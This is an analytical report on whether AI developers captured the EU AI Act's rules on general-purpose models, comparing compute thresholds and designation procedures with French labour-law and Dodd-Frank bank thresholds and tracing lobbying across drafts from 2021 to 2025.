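Many French labour laws begin to apply when a company reaches 50 employees, and French companies cluster just below that size. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, used this clustering to estimate the rules' cost to the whole economy. In an earlier version of the study, based on all French firms between 2002 and 2007, the loss came to less than 1% of GDP if wages could fall freely and more than 5% if they couldn't. Both estimates used the same firm counts. Clustering is a good measure of how firms respond near the threshold, but any claim about the wider economy depends on assumptions that can't be tested from the clustering.

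Workers lost most, large firms lost somewhat, and small firms gained because their bigger rivals bore costs that they did not. In Alvero and colleagues' simulation of American banks, by contrast, banks above $50 billion gained market share under Dodd-Frank, even though they faced the strictest rules, because mid-size banks held back their growth and fewer small banks entered the market. A threshold that exempts small firms can therefore still favour the largest ones. A large incumbent could benefit in this way without lobbying, so a rise in the market share of leading AI developers would be poor evidence that they had captured a definition.

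### Designation by a regulator: the MetLife case

A law can also let officials judge each company individually. Dodd-Frank did this for insurers and other financial companies that aren't banks. It created the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a panel of regulators that may place such a company under Federal Reserve supervision if its troubles could threaten the financial system. The council designated the insurer MetLife for supervision, and MetLife sued in January 2015.

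Judge Rosemary Collyer struck down the designation in March 2016. She accepted that MetLife was the kind of company the council could designate but found the process "fatally flawed", according to Simpson Thacher's *MetLife Wins Court Ruling Removing FSOC’s “Too-Big-to-Fail” Designation* (2016). Courthouse News reported that the council had departed from two of the standards in its own guidance and had refused to consider what the label would cost MetLife. The council appealed but settled in January 2018, under a new administration, according to Wikipedia's *MetLife Inc. v. Financial Stability Oversight Council*.

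A bank with $51 billion in assets had no comparable case to bring, because Congress had set the threshold itself and the bank's size was not in dispute. The banks had to persuade Congress to change the threshold, which took until eight years after Dodd-Frank passed. MetLife won in court in about 14 months. It never had to influence the wording of the law, so its victory isn't capture, although the settlement shows that a company may also win by waiting for friendlier officials.

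The EU's category of systemic risk combines the two methods. The 10^25 presumption works like the bank threshold, while the Commission's power to designate smaller models resembles the council's. European courts apply their own standards, so the American ruling doesn't predict how they would treat a designation. But a developer could challenge one on the same grounds, such as a departure from the Commission's published guidelines. Guidelines that make the standard clearer therefore also make it easier for companies to argue that the Commission has departed from it.

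### What carries over to AI

The bunching method mostly does not work for AI compute thresholds, because it needs many observations and few developers train models near a threshold. Suppose ten models lie close to a threshold and developers ignore it, so that each model is equally likely to fall on either side. Eight or more would still land below it about one time in 18, so a pattern that looks like avoidance could easily be luck. A later section counts the models around the actual thresholds.

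Training compute is also measured less well than bank assets. Banks report their assets to regulators every quarter, while AI developers file nothing comparable on training compute. Only banks within about 10% of the $10 billion line had reason to shrink. Errors within the Commission's 30% tolerance for compute estimates could hide a cluster that narrow or create a false one. Even a clear cluster below 10^25 wouldn't show whether companies had trained smaller models or chosen favourable ways of counting.

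Any cluster of AI models just under a legal threshold is also likely to be brief, and researchers might not see it before the technology or the threshold changed. The $50 billion line for banks stood for eight years, and a bank could stay just beneath it for many quarters. But a developer that holds one model under a threshold to avoid the duties soon has to train a stronger one to keep up with its rivals.

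Documentary evidence transfers to AI better than statistical evidence does. Becker asked for a specific number, which anyone can compare with the number in the 2018 law. The same comparison works for AI if it also covers the technical rules that follow the statute, since Silicon Valley Bank gained some of its most valuable relief from such rules. Alvero and colleagues' results give reason to be sceptical of developers' estimates of compliance costs.

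The swap exemption suggests that a regulator needs data on the activity it regulates to defend a threshold against the charge of capture. The CFTC could work out how much of the market each possible threshold would cover because the law required firms to report their swaps. No AI regulator has an equivalent record of training runs from which to work out how many models a new threshold would exempt.

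## General-purpose models in the drafts of the EU AI Act, 2021 to 2023

As with the American bank thresholds, the drafts of the EU AI Act make it possible to compare what parties requested on general-purpose models with what they got. The EU's institutions produced at least seven texts on these models between April 2021 and December 2023, and nearly every one treated them differently. Companies' letters, minutes of meetings and a paper by three governments show who wanted what at several stages.

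| Text | Category | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Commission proposal, April 2021 | None | Duties depend on a system's intended purpose |
| Council chair (Slovenia), November 2021 | General-purpose AI system | Exempt |
| Council chair (France), May 2022 | General-purpose AI system | Most high-risk duties, unless the provider rules out high-risk uses |
| Council position, December 2022 | General-purpose AI system | Some high-risk duties, postponed, with the same way out |
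| Parliament position, June 2023 | Foundation model | Seven duties, whatever the use |
| Council chair (Spain), 28 November 2023 | General-purpose AI model | Light duties for all, more above 10^26 operations |
| Political deal, December 2023 | General-purpose AI model | Light duties for all, more above 10^25 operations |

The first section's three-part test applies to each change in the drafts: whether developers requested it, whether their request caused it, and whether it harmed the Act's aims. Harm is hard to judge because the Act's opening recital sets two aims, a single market for AI products and a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights, and a change can serve one while damaging the other.

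### A law about uses

The Commission's 2021 proposal classified AI systems by the purpose their makers intended. Software for use in schools or immigration control could be high-risk, and its provider (the company that develops it and puts it on the market) would have to manage its risks, check its training data and document how it worked. The proposal had no category for models that can be used for many different purposes. *General Purpose AI Systems in the AI Act* (Boine and Rolnick, 2023) traces this gap to a 2020 white paper. The Commission kept the white paper's approach even though OpenAI had released GPT-3, a language model with no particular purpose, ten months before the proposal.

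*The Lobbying Ghost in the Machine* (Schyns, 2023), a report for the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, quotes minutes of a Council meeting that support that explanation. According to the minutes, the Commission had seen no need to define general-purpose systems "as only high-risk use is regulated". Large technology companies did lobby the Commission before April 2021, but Schyns says they pushed to let providers of high-risk systems assess themselves. There is no known request to leave general-purpose models out, so the omission looks like a design choice that later proved inadequate.

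Slovenia, which chaired the Council in late 2021, added general-purpose systems to the text in order to exempt them. Its draft, the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), added an Article 52a under which selling or using a general-purpose system would not trigger any of the Act's requirements. A company that used such a system for a high-risk purpose would become its provider and take on a provider's duties. Boine and Rolnick doubt that such a company could have met those duties, since it would have needed access to training data that the original developer held.

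Industry wanted responsibility divided in this way. Perrigo (2023) reports in the TIME article *Big Tech Is Already Lobbying to Water Down Europe's AI Rules* that the Software Alliance, a lobby group Microsoft founded, argued that the duties should fall on whoever puts a general-purpose system to a high-risk use. The file name of the group's position paper includes a 2021 date, so the request probably came before the Slovenian draft. Facebook also told the Commission in October 2021 that it was in touch with member states about the Act.

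There is still no evidence that the request led to the text of Article 52a. The Slovenian officials worked from written comments by 18 governments, and academics and interest groups had pointed out the gap in the Commission's proposal. Article 52a also made explicit an exemption that the proposal already implied, because a system without an intended purpose could hardly have a high-risk one. The exemption could have done real harm, but it lasted less than six months.

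### The Council's way out

France took over the Council presidency in January 2022 and reversed its predecessor's approach. Its text deleted Article 52a and brought into scope general-purpose systems "which may be used as high risk AI systems", according to Open Future's *French presidency proposal to include GPAI in scope* (2022). Providers of these systems would have to manage risks, check data, write technical documentation and inform users. Schyns obtained minutes from 17 May in which some governments welcomed the change and others held that general-purpose AI should "not be covered by the regulation".

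The French draft also exempted a provider from the duties if it had "explicitly excluded any high-risk uses" in the instructions that came with the system. Boine and Rolnick expected providers to do this in their terms of use, because the list of high-risk uses was narrow and specific. A developer could have avoided the duties and kept selling the same model by adding a sentence that ruled out recruitment, policing and the other listed uses.

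In 2022 companies lobbied against obligations for the developers of general-purpose models. In April a Google vice president, Marian Croak, argued publicly that firms adapting a general model to a risky task should be the ones to comply. In July Google sent the Commission a paper arguing that general-purpose systems "are not themselves high-risk" and that it would be difficult or impossible for them to meet the rules on data, human oversight and transparency. Microsoft signed an industry letter arguing that there was "no need" for a section on general-purpose AI. The US government raised much the same objections in a paper to the Czech Republic, the Council's next chair.

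*OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) made OpenAI's contribution public. Three OpenAI employees met Commission officials in June 2022 and expressed concern that general-purpose systems would count as high-risk by default. In September the company sent Commission and Council officials a seven-page paper, in which it conceded that customers could use GPT-3 in high-risk settings but argued that the model was not high-risk "by itself". OpenAI also described its safeguards at length, called them "industry-leading", and warned that the proposed wording could cover all of its general-purpose systems.

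The governments adopted their common position unanimously on 6 December 2022, according to the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024). They kept the general-purpose category, and they kept the exemption on condition that a provider ruled out high-risk uses in good faith. They also postponed the duties until the Commission had consulted, assessed the likely effects, and specified in an implementing act (a measure that member states supervise) how the duties should apply. Schyns expected this to take at least a year and a half.

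The exit is the more obviously harmful concession, since it would have let a developer leave the regime by writing a sentence. But it was already in the May draft, before Google's paper of July and OpenAI's of September, so neither paper can have caused it. The timing of the delay fits the companies' requests better. But they had asked for exclusion rather than a delay, several governments already opposed coverage, and the technical objection had support from people with nothing to gain. Boine and Rolnick wanted stronger rules for these models but agreed that a developer could not comply with duties written around a single known use.

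Some smaller companies disagreed with the large developers. The European Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology firms, told its members not to sign a Software Alliance letter against the proposals, according to Schyns. Excluding the original developers would have shifted compliance costs to the businesses that build on their models. Neither the exclusion nor the delay made it into the final law.

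### Parliament's foundation models

Council diplomats settled their text five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Parliament was still working on its own, and its political groups disagreed widely. The Greens and the Left wanted to treat any system with indeterminate uses as high-risk. The right-wing European Conservatives and Reformists wanted to exempt general-purpose systems unless somebody adapted them to a risky task. The centrist Renew group wanted to hold developers of general-purpose systems only to requirements on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

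In June 2023 Parliament adopted a separate regime for foundation models, which it defined as models "trained on broad data at scale", designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. This moved the duties from the finished product to the trained model. It also removed the exemption in the Council's draft, because the duties no longer depended on how the model was used. Every provider would have to reduce foreseeable risks with the help of independent experts, govern its training data, test the model throughout its life, limit energy use, write documentation, run a quality management system and register the model in an EU database. Providers of models that generate text or images would also have to guard against illegal output and publish a summary of the copyrighted material used in training. Parliament set no compute threshold, so the same duties would have applied to small foundation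 models as to GPT-4.

In a 2022 paper, OpenAI asked lawmakers to drop an amendment that would have made a system high-risk if its output could "falsely appear to a person to be human generated and authentic". The text that Parliament adopted did not include the amendment. Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, a network of civil liberties groups, told Perrigo that OpenAI "got what they asked for". An OpenAI spokesperson said that the company had also supported a separate category for foundation models.

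In February 2023, five months after OpenAI sent its paper, Schyns found Parliament moving towards a high-risk label for systems whose output looks human-made. Lawmakers later changed their minds, and the cause could have been OpenAI, other companies, or the view that a dedicated regime suited these models better. It is also doubtful that the change did harm. Parliament gave up a label that depended on how convincing a model's output was, and in exchange it imposed seven duties on every foundation model. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in May 2023 that the company might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply, though he soon withdrew the remark. The duties and his reaction make it unlikely that the text was written to OpenAI's order.

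### The revolt of November 2023

Negotiators from the Council, Parliament and Commission then had to merge two schemes. In the autumn, Parliament and Spain, the Council's new chair, supported a tiered approach. Under it, the most capable, "high-impact" foundation models would face adversarial testing before release and outside audits afterwards, according to Verfassungsblog's *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (2023). The talks stalled on 10 November, when Germany, France and Italy refused tighter rules for foundation models.

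Italy, France and Germany's short joint paper, *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023), proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" as an alternative. Developers would publish model cards describing each model's functioning, capabilities and limits, and an EU body could check that they did so. There would be no penalties at first, but after an observation period, sanctions could follow if developers repeatedly broke the codes and failed to correct the breaches. The governments also opposed having two tiers of foundation models. Their main argument was that "the inherent risks lie in the application of AI systems", so the law should regulate uses.

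That argument closely matches what companies had requested. In September 2023 CCIA Europe, a technology trade association, led 15 industry groups in urging negotiators to regulate only high-risk applications, not the underlying technology. Aleph Alpha, a German developer of language models, made the same demand in lobbying papers obtained by the German group LobbyControl. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) reports that the company's founder attended a German cabinet retreat in August 2023 and that its staff repeatedly met ministers and state secretaries, including the chancellor, that year.

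The French campaign centred on Mistral AI, founded in April 2023. Corporate Europe Observatory identifies its main lobbyist as Cédric O, France's minister for digital affairs until 2022. He had called for more regulation of AI while in office, but in 2023 he helped organise an open letter in which 150 European companies warned that the Act would endanger Europe's competitiveness. Mistral also attended a dinner with President Macron. Another guest, Stanislas Polu of the start-up Dust, wrote afterwards that he had been able to "see the highest instance of the state make an announcement based on" something he had said a week earlier.

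Polu's remark is the most direct evidence of cause in this history, but he worked for a different company and did not say that the announcement concerned the AI Act. The evidence for Italy is even weaker. Its officials attended an October meeting with French and German officials and industry representatives, but Corporate Europe Observatory names no Italian developer with comparable access. The argument about uses also predates Mistral. The Commission's 2021 proposal was based on it, so a German official could have found it there without help from Aleph Alpha.

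Corporate Europe Observatory nevertheless concludes that the two start-ups and large American companies "successfully captured the policy-making process". Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023), a law firm's commentary, also attributes the three governments' change of position to pressure from their domestic AI companies. The governments' paper easily meets the first part of the test and plausibly meets the second for France and Germany. Whether it meets the third depends on what the final text kept.

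The three governments did not get most of what they explicitly demanded. The December 2023 deal imposed two tiers of binding duties, backed by fines. On 1 December the governments were still withholding support from the Spanish compromise, according to Agence Europe's *‘AI Act’, Spanish Presidency of EU Council fine-tunes its compromise*. But their resistance, or the fear that the law would fail, appears to have weakened the minimum duties. Parliament's seven duties for every model were reduced to documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of the training content. The text also let developers comply through codes of practice, though the Commission must approve the codes.

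A drafting note suggests that the paper reached the people writing the law. The Spanish text of 28 November, the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), has a footnote to the documentation duty that reads "Add a recital referring to the possibility to use model cards". Model cards were the core of the three governments' proposal, published only days earlier. The idea was already common in the industry, though, so the footnote is only weak evidence.

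Whether the lower minimum standards harmed the public depends on who can best prevent a fault. The lawyer Hacker (2023) called the standards "extremely toothless" in *Statement on the AI Act Trilogue Results*. He argued that correcting a model once is cheaper than having a thousand businesses correct the same fault in their own products. He cited a study by the non-profit The Future Society, which put compliance at about 1% of development costs for models well below the frontier. The three governments answered that such rules were untested and would hold back European companies. Their objection has some force for small developers, for whom fixed costs weigh more, but they gave no figures to support it.

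The rules on general-purpose models are the best candidate for weak capture in the Act's drafting. Companies asked for lighter duties on models, France and Germany took up the request after close contact with them, and the final duties were lighter than those Parliament had proposed. There is no proof, however, that the two governments would have accepted Parliament's version without the lobbying.

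### Where the 10^25 line came from

None of the three institutions had included a compute threshold in its formal position, but the Spanish presidency's text of 28 November did. Under that text, a model would count as having high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^26 operations, and as having a significant effect on the EU market if at least 10,000 registered business users there could obtain it. The provider could try to rebut the classification. The same draft contained nearly the final definition of a "general-purpose AI model", which used the Council's phrase "general-purpose AI" but, like Parliament's position, covered the model itself.

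The first threshold, 10^26, was the one President Biden had used a month earlier in an executive order that made American developers report their largest training runs. The Spanish covering note does not explain the choice. By 7 December the negotiators had cut the threshold to 10^25, in a compromise that the news site Euractiv saw and that Open Future's *Final compromise language on GPAI systems and open source emerges* (2023) summarises. No reason is given for the new number either, and neither text shows which delegation proposed the cut.

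Hacker believed that only GPT-4, possibly Google's Gemini, and perhaps one or two other models on the market had passed 10^25. Corporate Europe Observatory, writing a few months later, counted only GPT-4. On those estimates, a threshold of 10^26 would probably have covered no model then on the market. A threshold of 10^24 would also have covered GPT-3.5, Claude and Bard, the models behind some of the most popular chatbots of the time. Hacker wanted that lower threshold and urged the Commission to adopt it later through a delegated act.

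The documented positions fell on both sides of the result. The three governments wanted no upper tier, while Hacker, in a statement published just after the deal, wanted one ten times wider. The 10^25 threshold may have been a compromise between delegations or a technical judgement that GPT-4 marked the frontier, and the record would look the same either way.

On the theory set out earlier, a company planning a model slightly above the threshold has the most reason to want it raised. OpenAI was in that position at 10^25, and a threshold of 10^26 would have helped it, but negotiators lowered the number instead. The threshold could also have been a barrier to foreign rivals, since it covered OpenAI but not Mistral or Aleph Alpha. However, the governments that spoke for the European firms opposed any second tier, which they had little reason to do if they wanted one that burdened only American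 companies. They may have expected their own companies to reach the threshold before long. No documented request for this threshold supports either theory of capture.

Other provisions also changed in those final days, when the threshold fell from 10^26 to 10^25 operations. The Spanish text required every provider of a general-purpose model to evaluate it using standard tests. The final rules require this only of providers of models with systemic risk, as *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* describes. The number of business users no longer had an automatic effect and became one of several criteria that officials weigh when they designate a model. As the Spanish draft's procedural article is worded, a widely sold model trained with 5 × 10^24 operations would have triggered a notification, but it would not under the final Act. The widely reported change to the threshold was stricter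 on developers, but these two less visible changes favoured them. The public texts do not show who asked for either of the two.

### The narrowing of "AI system"

Companies' requests match the changes more closely for the definition of an "AI system", which decides whether the Act applies to a product. The Commission's 2021 definition covered software built with a long list of techniques, including ordinary statistical methods. Slovenia added a requirement that a system work out how to reach its goals "by learning, reasoning or modelling", expressly to keep traditional software out. The Council's 2022 position dropped statistical methods from the list. The December 2023 deal adopted the approach of the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, and distinguished AI from simpler software, according to SwissCore's *Agreement reached on Artificial Intelligence Act*. While Parliament was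 preparing its position, the *Joint Industry Statement on the EU AI Act* had called for a definition in line with the OECD's that would leave out "non-AI tools", and DIGITALEUROPE (2023), a trade association, had also asked for alignment with the OECD. Consumer groups wanted the broadest possible definition. Yet the case for capture is weak, because there were good reasons to narrow the definition that didn't depend on the companies' interests. Hacker, who wanted strict rules for powerful models, also wanted a narrower definition, and complained that even the OECD wording could cover a sum function in a spreadsheet unless lawmakers gave the word "infers" a demanding meaning.

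### Governments' own reasons, and companies' defeats

France's change of position is the hardest fact to interpret. As chair of the Council in May 2022, France brought general-purpose systems into the draft Act, but in November 2023 it tried to exempt foundation models from binding regulation. The French AI company Mistral was founded between those dates. Its lobbyists may have changed the government's mind, or the government may have wanted to protect a national AI company even without being lobbied.

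The governments' statements partly support the second reading. In their joint paper, they write of helping "European players" to compete in a global race. In an internal memo of April 2023, the German economy ministry recommended making itself more visible in AI because the subject was attracting so much media attention, according to Corporate Europe Observatory. Ministers who want national champions, and the credit for them, have a motive to help companies even without lobbying. But they depend on the companies to tell them which rules would hurt, and Wagner's account of information applies here. A start-up's estimate of its own burden can shape policy even if the minister already wanted to help it.

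Mistral's Arthur Mensch called the final Act "perfectly manageable for us", and Aleph Alpha's Jonas Andrulis praised "significant improvements on the finish line". The start-ups' approval is weak evidence of their influence, though, because both were below the threshold and would have been comfortable with it whoever had chosen it.

Some critics suspected that Mistral had also been lobbying for a larger company. The journalist Luca Bertuzzi reported that lobbying by Microsoft, Google and others had faded towards the end of the talks, when Mistral was making their case. In February 2024 Microsoft announced a partnership with Mistral that included a €15 million investment, and Green members of Parliament asked the Commission to examine whether Mistral had been a front. The timing justified the question but does not show that Mistral was a front, since it had its own reasons for opposing the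 rules.

People outside the industry also got several things they wanted. More than 50 institutions and experts had argued against exempting general-purpose AI in an open letter of April 2023, and the final Act did not exempt it. Experts wrote to the German government on 28 November 2023 that dropping foundation models would be "a historic failure", and the deal kept them in. The December compromise made all providers report energy consumption, whereas Spain, in its note of 28 November, had only asked governments whether the codes of practice for models with systemic risk could cover it. The compromise also kept Parliament's demand for a public summary of training content, but with protection for trade secrets.

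In its November note, Spain intended to insist on implementing acts, which give governments a larger part in later changes. The final Act also followed Parliament's preference here, letting the Commission update the compute threshold by delegated act. This matters for capture because it moved the next argument about the threshold away from governments with companies to protect and towards officials in Brussels, and made a technical body the place to lobby.

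A researcher who doubts that OpenAI's paper caused an amendment to disappear has equal reason to doubt that the critics' letters caused these successes. The text moved the critics' way, but Parliament had already held most of these positions. The developers' defeats do rule out the strongest claim, that developers dictated the category. By Carpenter and Moss's measure, the Act is also still better than the original proposal, which placed no duties on general-purpose models as such.

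### What the closed talks hide

Most of the conversations linking companies' requests to the drafts left no public record. Council diplomats do not have to declare their meetings with lobbyists, and many member states have no register that would list them. An unnamed EU official told Schyns that such contacts are each state's own responsibility. In Parliament, only the members leading on a law had to report their meetings, while assistants, who do much of the drafting, did not.

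The largest gap in the record is the final negotiations, which lasted 36 hours. Spain circulated its November text as a restricted document, which lists questions for the delegations but not their answers. The best evidence on the compromise over the 10^25 compute threshold came from a journalist who had seen a draft. Nobody outside the room can tell whether any delegation traded a lower threshold for fewer duties, or which one.

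The released records are also a biased sample. Schyns and TIME obtained company papers through freedom of information requests to EU institutions, so the papers cover lobbying in Brussels far better than lobbying at a dinner in Paris. Campaigners mostly look for corporate letters, and there is no comparable collection of what trade unions, publishers or charities sent to the same officials. The most useful missing documents would be the delegations' written comments on the Spanish draft, which could show which governments objected to the evaluation duty and to the figure of 10^26.

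## Systemic risk in EU guidelines and the code of practice, 2024 to 2026

The December 2023 talks fixed the 10^25 compute threshold but left much of its meaning to officials in Brussels. Over the next three years, the Commission and the experts it appointed decided how to count compute, who takes on the duties when one company adapts another's model, and which risks a developer has to study. Part of this work is better documented than the talks, because the Commission published draft guidelines in April 2025 and the final version that July, and some of the replies to the draft are public.

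### How a model gets the label

A company planning a training run of 2.3 × 10^25 operations would exceed the 10^25 threshold above which Article 51 presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities. The company must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that the model will cross the threshold. It usually knows this before training starts because developers have to allocate compute in advance, as Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* explains. The notice must give the compute estimate to two significant figures and explain the method.

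The company may attach to its notification an argument that its model poses no systemic risk. Since the Act ties systemic risk to high-impact capabilities, the obvious argument is that the model isn't among the most capable. The European Commission wants benchmark results, or forecasts if the model doesn't exist yet, and it requires evidence "manifestly calling into question" the presumption. Before rejecting the argument, it sends the company a draft decision and hears its response. If it accepts the argument, the duties end on the day the company learns of the decision, but the company must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

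The law firm DLA Piper expects rebuttal to be difficult, because a company may have to show that unplanned abilities have not emerged and will not emerge. But a company with a model just above the 10^25 FLOP threshold has a better case each year, because the threshold is fixed while the bar for high-impact capabilities rises with the best models.

The rebuttal procedure lets the Commission exempt individual models from the systemic-risk rules without changing the threshold, and outsiders can hardly follow it. The guidelines give the company a right to be heard and to see its file, but they describe no role for competitors or campaigners. Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, so a designation should become public, but the only public sign of a successful rebuttal would be the model's absence from that list.

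The Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific advisory panel. Annex XIII, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models with Systemic Risk*, lists the factors officials must weigh. They include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, the compute, the kinds of input and output, benchmark results, and reach among businesses and other users. The Commission explained in *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) that a smaller model could pose systemic risk through its reach or through scaffolding, the software that developers build around a model. A designated company may ask for a reassessment after six months, but only if it has new reasons.

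Changing the systemic-risk threshold itself requires a delegated act. If a company persuades officials to raise it, the change also benefits competitors whose models fall between the old threshold and the new one.

### What changed between April and July 2025

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, wrote the draft. Its *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission Guidelines to clarify the scope* (2025) proposed presuming that a model was general-purpose if it could generate text or images and its training took more than 10^22 operations. The July figure was ten times higher, at 10^23.

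The Commission said it changed the threshold because it had dropped research-only models from its sample, and the examples behind the two figures allow a check of that reason. The April draft relied on four models, trained with 3 × 10^21, 2 × 10^22, 7.5 × 10^22 and 1.2 × 10^23 operations. The July list omits the two smallest. The midpoint of the other two, on the multiplicative scale that such thresholds use, is 9.5 × 10^22, almost exactly the new threshold. The Commission also added six examples, all above 10^23. Its stated reason could therefore explain the whole change without any lobbying. The choice of the six additions is harder to check because the Commission gives their sizes and training data but not their names.

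The July text also disadvantaged some developers. It added speech and video to the outputs that count. It also dropped an April example in which a model trained only on computer code could fall outside the category because coding is a narrow task, and a footnote now treats code as text. This change probably matters more than the higher figure to a company selling a powerful coding model, since such a model would be far above both the old and new figures.

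The rules for counting compute also moved in both directions. In April the AI Office was willing to accept approximations that changed the result by less than 5%, while the final July text allows a 30% margin on the whole estimate. The two percentages measure slightly different things, but the later one is much more forgiving. The July text also spelled out the exclusion for distillation and added one for reward models, which score a model's answers during training. DLA Piper wrongly describes the distillation rule as including the original model's compute, so even specialist lawyers can misread these rules.

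The final text is stricter about when developers must notify the Commission. In the April draft, the AI Office expected a company to estimate only its pre-training compute before it began. Pre-training is the large first run that gives a model its general abilities. The final text, published in July, requires an estimate that covers all the planned training. Under the draft, a company planning 9 × 10^24 operations of pre-training and 3 × 10^24 of reinforcement learning would have had nothing to report at the outset. Under the final text, its estimate is 1.2 × 10^25, and it must notify the Commission.

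Companies that adapt other people's models got the largest relief. Under the April draft, such a company would have become a provider if its modification took more than a third of the legal compute threshold, or about 3 × 10^21 operations for the ordinary duties and 3 × 10^24 for the systemic-risk duties. In July the Commission changed this to a third of the original model's compute, and kept a third of the legal threshold only for companies that can't find out or estimate the original model's compute. If the original model took 3 × 10^24 operations, the trigger for the ordinary duties rose more than 300-fold, from 3 × 10^21 to 10^24. If it took 6 × 10^25, the trigger for the systemic-risk duties rose from 3 × 10^24 to 2 × 10^25.

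The Commission's reason is that training on the same extra data takes more compute on a larger model, so a fixed number would weigh most on companies that adapt large models. The arithmetic is right, but the Commission also assumes that a modification below the new trigger usually changes little. DLA Piper disputes this, having seen institutions materially change an open model's abilities with fairly small data sets and far less than a third of the original compute.

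The draft also had a rule for adding compute together, which the final guidelines omit. Suppose one company releases a model trained with 9 × 10^24 operations and another trains it further with 2 × 10^24, for a total of 1.1 × 10^25. Under the draft, the second company would have had the systemic-risk duties, provided it could be expected to know how much compute the first had used. Under the final text, it normally isn't a provider at all, because it used less than a third of the original model's training compute. The first company stayed below the 10^25 threshold, so nobody has to assess the systemic risks of the finished model.

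### Who asked for the changes

*Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act* is a position paper in the German parliament's lobby register, and its text names no author. It proposes that the Commission raise the compute threshold from 10^25 to 10^26, ideally before August 2025, and let companies choose a test of capabilities instead. It also proposes leaving synthetic data out of the compute count, arguing that nobody can isolate the compute behind the part of a synthetic data set that ends up in training. Finally, it proposes abolishing the adding-up rule, arguing that a company just under the threshold might avoid small safety improvements for fear of crossing it.

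The Business Software Alliance (BSA), which had lobbied on the Act's first drafts, called the compute thresholds arbitrary. BSA (2025) asked for a test of a model's core capabilities, and wanted companies that modify a model to count as providers only if they significantly increased those capabilities and the associated risks. AFME, an association of banks and other financial firms, accepted the 10^22 threshold as reasonable in its *Commission Guidelines to Clarify the Scope of the General-purpose AI Rules* (2025), but did not want ordinary fine-tuning to change a bank's legal status. It also pointed out that developers often refuse to disclose their compute, so their customers can't apply a rule based on it.

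| Point | April draft | July guidelines | Documented request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line for a general-purpose model | 10^22 | 10^23 | BSA opposed any compute line; AFME accepted 10^22 |
| Private synthetic data | Counted | Counted, discarded samples included | *Key concerns*: leave it out |
| Accuracy of the estimate | Shortcuts up to 5% | Within 30% | *Key concerns*: allow flexible methods |
| Company that modifies a model | A third of the legal line | A third of the original's compute | BSA and AFME: cover fewer modifications |
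| Original plus modification above 10^25 | Systemic-risk duties for the modifier | No such rule | *Key concerns*: remove it |
| Line for systemic risk | 10^25 | 10^25 | *Key concerns*: raise it to 10^26 |

The adding-up rule is the closest match. A lobbying paper asked the Commission to remove it, and the rule disappeared, leaving a gap in coverage. This doesn't prove that the lobbying caused the change. The argument that modifiers often don't know the original compute was correct, and banks with no model of their own had made a similar point. The Commission had also taken advice from a pool of experts run by its Joint Research Centre and, on 30 June, shown governments a version of the text. Either could have prompted the change.

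The Commission granted little of what the same paper requested on synthetic data, since it exempted only publicly available data. Guidelines could not have raised the threshold to 10^26, as the paper also requested, because the threshold is set in the Act. The Commission did not adopt a delegated act to change it that summer.

The earlier prediction that developers would get their way on such details was only partly right. Industry got a wider margin of error and lighter rules on modification. But the Commission kept its position on synthetic data, required earlier estimates and refused to let companies cite planned safeguards to contest the systemic-risk label.

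### The code of practice and its list of risks

The guidelines settle who has the duties, and a separate code of practice turns those duties into specific measures. Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show by other means how it complies, and can expect more requests for information and for access to its models. The Commission focuses on whether signatories follow the code, and may reduce their fines because of measures they took under it. The code's list of risks therefore does much to determine what "systemic risk" means in practice.

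Thirteen experts appointed by the Commission began drafting in September 2024, with comments from about 1,000 participants, according to Kroet in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*, a report for the broadcaster Euronews. Their first draft, of November 2024, had six systemic risks:

- help with cyberattacks
- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of human control over AI
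- the use of AI to automate AI research
- large-scale persuasion and manipulation
- large-scale discrimination

The code's third draft, published in March 2025, required companies to assess four risks: cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, and harmful manipulation. It moved discrimination to a longer list of risks that companies only had to consider, which also included other threats to fundamental rights.

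The final code, published in July 2025, kept the same four systemic risks. It also requires signatories to follow a structured process to identify others, including risks to public health, safety and fundamental rights. Signatories must always assess the four, but they largely decide for themselves whether to include a risk of discrimination.

Whether the code's treatment of discrimination harmed the law's purpose is a close question. The Commission's 2024 explanation of the Act, drawing on one of the Act's recitals, gave "harmful discrimination or disinformation at scale" as an example of a systemic risk, so the code is narrower than the Act. But the Act also defines systemic risk as specific to the most capable models, and even a simple program for sorting job applications can discriminate. An expert with no ties to industry could have concluded that discrimination belongs under the Act's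 rules for high-risk uses such as hiring. The argument for including it in the code is that a fault in one widely used model can reappear in every product built on it.

Industry wanted a narrower code. BSA complained in March 2025 about obligations that went beyond the Act, and the US mission to the EU wrote to the Commission objecting to the code. Neither is known to have asked for the assessment of discrimination risks in particular to become optional.

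### Access to the drafting

In April 2025 two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, published an investigation into who had access to the experts. After interviewing insiders and analysing lobbying papers, they concluded that technology companies had "enjoyed structural advantages" and had weakened the rules for advanced AI. Companies that develop large models, including fifteen American ones such as Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and OpenAI, had attended dedicated workshops with the chairs of the drafting groups. In the workshops open to civil society groups, publishers and smaller firms, participants could mostly only vote with emojis on questions and comments posted to an online platform.

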